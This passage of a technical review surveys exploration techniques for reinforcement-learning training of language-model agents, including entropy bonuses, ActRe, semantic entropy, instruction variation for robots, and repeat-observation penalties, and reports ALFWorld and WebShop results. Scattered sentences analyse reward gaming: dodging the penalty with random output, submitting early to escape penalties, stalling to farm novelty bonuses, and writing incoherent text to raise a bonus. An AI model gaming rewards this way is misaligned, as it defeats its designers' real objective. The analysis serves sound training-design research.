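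Wang and colleagues tested the multiplier and the clarity bonus separately and together on multi-step search questions with a 32-billion-parameter model. Training with DAPO alone gave an average score of 62.0. Adding the multiplier raised it to 63.7, adding the clarity bonus raised it to 64.2, and adding both raised it to 65.3. The multiplier helped most on unfamiliar question sets (3.9 points), and the clarity bonus helped most on familiar ones (2.6 points).

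With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, EMPG raised GRPO's success rate from 65.6% to 73.7%. In the direct comparison by Zhao and colleagues, EMPG raised it much less, from 68.0% to 69.8%, while AEM reached 76.8%. On WebShop, EMPG reached 66.7% and AEM 70.6%. The choice of comparison group may explain most of the WebShop gap, because AEM reached only 66.1% when it compared responses across the whole batch. Some tasks make the model more uncertain than others, so comparing responses across tasks partly measures differences between the tasks.

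Earlier work on reasoning had found that training mainly changes tokens with high entropy. In more than 9,000 ALFWorld steps, Wang and colleagues found that the entropy of confident steps changed substantially too. This supports measuring whole steps rather than single tokens, although the steps again include the reasoning.

### Reasoning before acting

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, measured entropy only over the command's tokens. The entropy was lower when the model wrote its reasoning first than when it gave the command directly. They call this "exploration contraction" and argue that the reasoning commits the model to a command before it writes one, so the agent tries fewer actions during training.

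The measurement alone does not establish that the agent tries fewer actions, because the choice may have moved into the reasoning. Suppose the model writes "eggs are usually in the fridge" half the time and "someone may have left them out" the other half, and each line determines the command that follows. The entropy of the command given the reasoning is zero, but over many attempts the agent goes to each place half the time, so the entropy over executed actions is 0.69 nats. Sampling many responses in the same situation and counting the different commands would show how much variety was lost.

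The training results give the idea more support. Reasoning clearly helped models without reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 45.0% to 22.7% when reasoning was removed. But when Zhang and Zhang trained models with GRPO or DAPO, removing the reasoning raised success in every case, though with PPO it lowered success in three of four cases.

Their remedy, Act-before-Reasoning (ActRe), has two stages. In the first, the model writes the command and then a justification for it, and the program raises the sampling temperature on the command's key tokens, such as those that determine where the agent goes. In the second, the model goes back to reasoning before it writes the command, as it will in use. The table gives success rates with GRPO, in per cent.

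| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 73 | 57 | 78 | 65 |
| Higher temperature for all tokens | 75 | 56 | 80 | 63 |
| Entropy bonus | 78 | 60 | 82 | 66 |
| ActRe | 83 | 64 | 86 | 69 |
| No reasoning | 84 | 63 | 87 | 73 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, where ordinary GRPO scored 73, 60, 78 and 66. ActRe did better than the methods that add randomness to all tokens, but in three of the four settings it did worse, sometimes only slightly, than training without reasoning. Zhang and Zhang keep the reasoning because they consider it important for robustness and for unfamiliar tasks.

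Of the experiments so far, this one most directly supports treating the action as the unit to vary. Doubling the temperature for every token, from 0.6 to 1.2, helped little on ALFWorld and slightly hurt performance on WebShop. Most of ActRe's gain came from the order of writing, since the smaller model still reached 81% on ALFWorld and 61% on WebShop without the extra temperature on the command. But the ordinary entropy bonus gained four or five points on ALFWorld, so some of the variety in tokens went beyond paraphrase.

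### Grouping outputs by meaning

A program can tell when two ALFWorld commands do the same thing, but for search queries or free conversation it has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which relies on this judgment. To compute it, a program samples several outputs, groups those that imply each other, adds up the probabilities in each group, and calculates the entropy over the groups.

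*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applies semantic entropy to mathematics by grouping solutions with the same final answer. Suppose a model writes eight different, equally likely solutions, of which five give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The entropy over texts is log 8, or 2.08 nats, and the semantic entropy, which is over the answers, is 0.90 nats. The difference of 1.18 nats comes from variation among solutions that reach the same answer.

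Semantic entropy would make a poor bonus in this setting because only one answer can be right, and spreading probability over several answers would reward wrong ones. Cao and colleagues instead use it to estimate difficulty, training first on the problems where the model's answers agree. They combine this ordering with a KL penalty on low-entropy tokens. Across six benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% with the combination, 40.8% with GRPO and an entropy bonus, and 34.9% with GRPO alone. These averages do not separate the effect of the ordering from that of the penalty. *SEED-GRPO* (2025) reduces the advantages on problems with high semantic entropy, which resembles AEM's smaller updates for uncertain responses.

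The result also depends on how the program forms the groups. Grouping by final answer treats an algebraic proof and a geometric one as the same. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) makes the general criticism that the measure can miss differences in structure within a group.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety only among correct solutions. It adds a bonus to the GRPO objective for "effective entropy", the sum of −p log p over correct responses. The bonus improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The model trained with the bonus also used more distinct strategies across equal numbers of correct solutions to the same problems.

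Effective entropy depends on both correctness and variety, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gives each of two correct responses with probability 0.25, the effective entropy is 0.69 nats. If both probabilities rise to 0.5, so that the model is always right, the effective entropy is still 0.69 nats. For long responses, whose probabilities are tiny, the bonus in practice works as an extra reward for correct responses, larger for less likely ones.

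For mathematics, this supports making the correct response the unit to vary. That choice is harder to apply to agents, because a bonus for unlikely successes would also reinforce any pointless steps in a successful attempt.

### Varying the instruction

A model's behaviour also depends on its prompt. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, use this to train robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The usual way to explore is to add randomness to the movements. This produces slight variations on the same behaviour, which helps little if the behaviour itself is wrong.

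In one simulated task, a robot instructed to "close the microwave" picked up a mug instead, moved it towards the microwave and stalled. When instructed to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the robot sometimes closed the door, with no change to the model's weights.

Jiang and colleagues find such instructions with a second model that analyses recordings of failed attempts for what went wrong and suggests new wording. The robot keeps one instruction for a whole attempt, and its reward depends only on whether it completes the original task. PPO trains the robot on these attempts. Each update uses the average of the log-probabilities under the new and original instructions, so that the behaviour carries over to the original instruction. As the robot improves, it receives the original instruction more often.

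Keeping one instruction throughout an attempt has the same advantage as keeping one hypothesis in Thompson sampling. As in the earlier examples, a robot that made 20 two-way choices at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. If one instruction in ten leads the robot to make each correct choice with probability 0.9, then picking an instruction at random for each attempt succeeds about once in 80 attempts. Under one of these instructions, the entropy of each choice is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for random choices, so most of the useful variety comes from changing the instruction between attempts.

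The table shows success rates in per cent on three simulated tasks that Jiang and colleagues chose to illustrate different patterns of learning.

| Task and method | Start | 30 updates | 120 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, random movements | 0.0 | 65.2 | 93.5 |
| First task, varied instructions | 24.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Second task, random movements | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second task, varied instructions | 4.3 | 29.5 | 77.7 |
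| Third task, random movements | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Third task, varied instructions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.8 |

On the third task, the new instructions produced no successes at first, so the later improvement may have come from training on other tasks at the same time. On three tasks with a real robot arm, varied instructions led to more than twice the success rate of random movements after 128 attempts per task.

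When the researchers replaced the instructions with random paraphrases of the original, the robot learned no better than with random movements, so variety in wording was not enough. Adding random changes to the model's weights and keeping them for a whole attempt also worked less well than the instructions, so consistency within an attempt was not enough either. The instructions helped because the second model wrote them in response to specific failures. This supports varying the instruction for robots, provided that something guides the choice of instruction.

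The evidence is much weaker for language-model tasks. On competitive programming problems, varied prompts sped up early learning, but ordinary training gave better final results. On mathematics problems, varied prompts helped modestly at first and made no difference by the end. A likely reason is that a language model already interprets the original problem correctly, so rewording the problem changes its approach less than rewording an instruction changes the behaviour of a robot that reaches for the wrong object. Jiang and colleagues also note that a new instruction can only produce movements that the robot's model can already make.

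## Penalising repeated observations instead of rewarding random actions

A designer can measure variety in what the agent reaches or sees, called visitation entropy, rather than in the tokens, responses, commands or instructions it sends to the environment. If an agent chooses at random among commands that all leave it in the same room, its visitation entropy is zero, however high its policy entropy.

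### Exploration without a reward

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent could usefully learn in an environment that gives no reward. One answer is a policy that spreads its time over the states as evenly as possible. If d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps discounted, the goal is to maximise −Σ d(s) log d(s).

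No fixed reward can express this goal, because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent already goes there. The algorithm therefore builds up a collection of policies by repeating three steps:

1. It estimates d(s) for the current collection.
2. It gives each state a reward of roughly −log d(s), so rarely visited states earn more.
3. It finds a good policy for that reward and adds it to the collection with a small weight.

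Suppose the agent spends 90% of its time in one room and 10% in another. The rewards are about 0.11 and 2.30, so the new policy goes to the second room. If the new policy is mixed with the old one at a weight of 0.1, the second room's share rises to 19% and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.49 nats. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) replaces the repeated estimates with updates that resemble value learning, and tests this method in deterministic grid worlds.

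*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes visitation entropy from trajectory entropy, which is the entropy of the whole path through an episode, taken as a single random outcome. In a deterministic environment, trajectory entropy is the expected sum of the policy's entropy at each step, so it matches soft actor-critic's bonus apart from α and discounting.

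The table compares two agents in a deterministic house with four rooms. One visits all four in the same order in every episode. The other picks a room at random at the start and stays there. All steps count equally, and the values are in nats.

| Agent | Trajectory entropy | Visitation entropy, all episodes together | Visitation entropy, one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tour | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
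| One random room | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

An agent that has to find an egg needs variety within an episode, which the last column shows. Hazan and colleagues' measure corresponds to the middle column and is the same for both agents. Tiapkin and colleagues calculate visitation entropy separately for each step number and add up the results, so the fixed tour would score zero.

Partial observability is a further problem because the agent can count only what it observes. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino et al., 2024) warns that the entropy of observations can differ greatly from the entropy of the true states. In ALFWorld, a failed command at the fridge and one at the microwave both return "Nothing happens", although the agent is in two different places. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and Restelli, 2024) derives bounds on the difference between the two entropies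 that depend only on how the environment turns states into observations.

### A penalty for seeing the same thing twice

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, apply this idea to language-model agents. They start from two failures of trained agents in ALFWorld. In one, the agent repeats an invalid command and gets the same error message until it runs out of steps. In the other, the agent ignores the current observation in its reasoning and goes back and forth between the fridge and the microwave without finishing the task.

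Their remedy is an intrinsic reward. A program starts each episode with an empty list and adds each new observation to it. If an observation exactly matches one already on the list, the program subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward. Otherwise, the reward doesn't change.

The table shows five observations in order, where A and B are descriptions of two places. Entropy here is the visitation entropy of the observations so far.

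| Step | Observation | Penalty | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No | 0 |
| 2 | B | No | 0.69 |
| 3 | A | Yes | 0.64 |
| 4 | "Nothing happens" | No | 1.04 |
| 5 | "Nothing happens" | Yes | 1.05 |

A new observation always raises the entropy. The repeat at step 3 lowers it, but the repeat at step 5 raises it slightly because the error message was still rarer than A. Dupty and colleagues prove that a repeat cannot raise the entropy if that observation's share so far is at least exp(−H), where H is the current entropy. At step 3, the share of A was 0.50, equal to the threshold. At step 5, the share of the error message was 0.25, below the threshold of 0.35.

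The number of repeats is more closely related to visitation entropy over a whole episode. If D of an episode's L observations are repeats, the agent has seen L − D different observations, and the entropy lies between log L − ((D + 1)/L) log(D + 1) and log(L − D). For the five observations above, these bounds are 0.95 and 1.10. Both bounds fall as D rises, so fewer repeats generally mean higher entropy.

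The rule also discourages invalid commands in general. Since the error message never changes, every failure after the first in an episode brings a penalty, even if the agent tries a different command. Failed commands can still be informative, although Dupty and colleagues argue that avoiding them loses no information because they change nothing. If an agent tries three keys in a lock and gets the same message each time, each failure rules out another key, but the rule penalises the second and third tries.

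### Why not pay for novelty?

Dupty and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for new observations may collect them instead of doing its task. Their method penalises repeated observations and adds no reward for new ones.

A bonus of c for each new observation gives exactly c more reward at every step than a penalty of c for each repeat, so the choice between them matters only when the agent can change the length of the episode. In ALFWorld, failed episodes all last 50 steps, so both schemes rank them the same way. But a success ends the episode early. With a novelty bonus of 1/40 of the success reward and no discounting, an agent holding the egg could open 20 more drawers before finishing and earn an extra half of a success reward, whereas with the penalty it would gain nothing by delaying.

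The size of the penalty also matters. Dupty and colleagues set the penalty for each repeat to 1/40 of the success reward, so 50 repeats in an episode add up to a penalty of 1.25 times that reward. At 1/100, the total penalty could reach at most half the success reward, and results matched those without a penalty. At 1/10, it could reach five times the success reward, and training became unstable.

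Either scheme can change which policy is best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) cites a 1999 theorem that an added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if it is the discounted change in some fixed score attached to states. A count of repeats within an episode does not have this form.

### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

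Dupty and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 300 updates, using PPO with the penalty. The table gives success rates in per cent for models of the same size. ProxMO is a 2026 method that adjusts credit according to task difficulty and the similarity of states.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
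| Feng and colleagues' GRPO variant | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| ProxMO | 90.6 | 67.1 |
| PPO with repeat penalty | 94.0 | 78.3 |

All the rows except the last come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Dupty and colleagues also retrained Feng and colleagues' variant and compared single checkpoints on 128 ALFWorld episodes. In familiar rooms, the variant succeeded in 89.1% of episodes and the penalised agent in 95.3%, a difference of eight episodes. In new rooms, the rates were 82.8% and 94.5%. The two agents still differed in both training algorithm and penalty.

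The paper's measurements of behaviour are inconsistent. In one comparison with the retrained variant on ALFWorld, the penalty agent had lower rates of invalid actions (2.79% versus 4.08%) and repetition (11.5% versus 45.3%). In a second comparison, based on step-by-step logs, it again repeated observations less often (8.7% of steps versus 16.7%), but its invalid commands were slightly more common (2.6% versus 2.0%). The first comparison counts repeated actions as well as repeated observations, which could partly explain why its repetition figures are higher. It can't explain why the variant's average episode lasted 32 steps in one comparison and 15 in the other.

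The logs do support the narrower claim that the penalised agent repeated failed commands less often than the variant, 10 times in 128 episodes compared with 19.

The best evidence for the penalty comes from a controlled test. Dupty and colleagues trained two PPO agents, one with the penalty and one without, for 100 updates with the same settings, games and random seed. The table shows their results on ALFWorld.

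| Measure | Familiar rooms, no penalty | Familiar rooms, penalty | New rooms, no penalty | New rooms, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Valid commands | 68.0% | 82.4% | 67.8% | 81.9% |
| Different places visited | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Found the object it needed | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |

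The penalty helped the agent both search for objects and finish tasks. In familiar rooms, the agent completed 66% of the tasks in which it had found the object, compared with 51% without the penalty. In one game, both agents picked up a mug that they had to cool. The agent without the penalty kept trying to go where it already was, and 31 of its 50 commands returned "Nothing happens". The agent with the penalty took the mug to the fridge and finished in eight steps.

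The agents differed in repeated observations before they differed in success, which fits the explanation that less repetition led to more success. After 50 updates, repeated observations in training had fallen to 51.5% with the penalty and 66.1% without it, while success in training was still about 21% for both agents. Each agent was trained only once, so the size of the gain in success is uncertain.

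WebShop had no such controlled test. The penalised agent's repetition rate was 40.8%, only slightly below the retrained variant's 43.3%, so it is unclear whether less repetition caused the higher success rate. Invalid actions fell from 0.14% to 0.09%, but this rate counts only badly formatted outputs. If the agent clicks a missing button, WebShop ignores the click and returns the same page, so the action is penalised as a repeated observation but not counted as invalid.

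### When repetition is a poor guide

Exact matching works in ALFWorld because the simulator builds its feedback from fixed templates. A web page with a clock would look new every minute, so the agent could keep reloading it without a penalty. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing observations by meaning in such environments. They also argue that an agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state, since it doesn't write the observations itself. But an agent in a computer terminal could avoid it by printing a new random number at each step, and a shopping agent could do so by repeatedly changing a word in its search query.

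Some tasks also require going back. In the egg task described at the start, the agent took the heated egg to countertop 1, which it had already searched. The countertop had not changed, so its description would probably be the same and bring a penalty. The penalty is 1/40 of the success reward, so one necessary return reduces the total reward only slightly. In a shopping task, an agent that goes back to the search results after each product is penalised more often, although comparing products is a sensible way to shop.

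The agent may also be unable to tell that it is repeating itself, because the penalty depends on the whole episode but the prompt contains only the most recent observations. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) deleted the latest completed action and its result from a model's history. The model then repeated that action 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. A penalty can still teach an agent to search in a fixed order, which needs less memory.

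Finally, new observations don't always help an agent complete its task. In failed episodes in familiar rooms, repeated observations made up 72% of steps for Feng and colleagues' variant but only 27% for the penalised agent, which kept finding new things until it ran out of steps. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes small models in ALFWorld that only looked around and never started the task. The paper's reward therefore includes a penalty for loops and another for taking ten or more actions without picking up or moving anything.

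### Other tests of novelty and repetition

Chen and colleagues also tested a repeat penalty by itself. Their main benchmark, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. They define a loop as repeating a call and getting the same result, so checking something again after it has changed doesn't count. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a summarised history looped in 57.3% of tasks. GRPO training with a penalty for each looping action cut this to 15.0%, but the success rate did not improve (25.1% before, 24.7% after).

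One reason may be that the agent learned to give up. CodeGym lets an agent submit an answer at any time, which also lets it avoid further penalties. At points where the untrained model had looped, it submitted an answer 3.6% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the model trained with the penalty. An ALFWorld agent cannot end a task this way. Chen and colleagues also did not use GRPO to train the agent on task success, so nothing in this test rewarded it for using the saved steps well.

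Their own method, DeLoop, pairs each looping action with the first later action that broke the loop, and trains the model to prefer the later one. For the same model, loops fell to 6.1% with little change in success, but success rose by about seven percentage points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Repeated calls that returned something new also fell, from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps, so the training suppressed some useful checks along with the loops.

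*3SPO* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards new observations instead. The agent tries up to eight actions from the same state and earns a reward for each one that leads to an observation it has not yet seen in the episode. This reward is given less weight the more often the agent has visited that state. Other terms reward success and progress towards states from which the agent usually succeeds. Removing the novelty reward lowered success from 95.4% to 88.4% on ALFWorld and from 79.5% to 72.1% on WebShop, in tests with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Dupty and colleagues used.

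In this design, a novelty reward and a repeat penalty are equivalent, because 3SPO compares actions from the same state and subtracts their average reward, which cancels any constant difference between the two. The experiment therefore also supports penalising repeats, and it provides the WebShop test that Dupty and colleagues lack.

Rewarding novelty does not always help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with an extra reward for retrieving a set of paragraphs that was new in the current training batch. It did no better than an agent rewarded only for correct answers. Each question came with only ten paragraphs, so there was little to discover. Rewarding correct answers had mainly improved how the agent used the paragraphs it retrieved, which a reward for different searches does not address.

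Whether something can count as new again in a later episode also matters. *3SPO* and the repeat penalty start afresh in each episode, which suits a kitchen where the eggs are in a different place each time. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) trains agents to explore web applications and never counts the same discovery twice, because otherwise an agent could earn rewards by cycling through a few pages. A discovery here means running a part of the application's code for the first time. Under this rule, an agent could not keep earning rewards by watching a clock change, but the designer needs access to the code.

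Other methods look for novelty in the model's own output. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability and caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can raise this kind of bonus by writing incoherent text. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures novelty in the model's internal representations, because there are too many possible texts for counting exact repeats to work well.

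*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that varied actions are not enough for curiosity and that the agent must also improve its predictions of how the environment will respond. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) applies this principle to agents that see images, treating the gap between the predicted and actual observation as a sign of novelty. If an agent has already found nine empty drawers, "drawer 10 is empty" is still new text and avoids the repeat penalty, but the agent could have predicted it and so would receive little reward based on prediction error.
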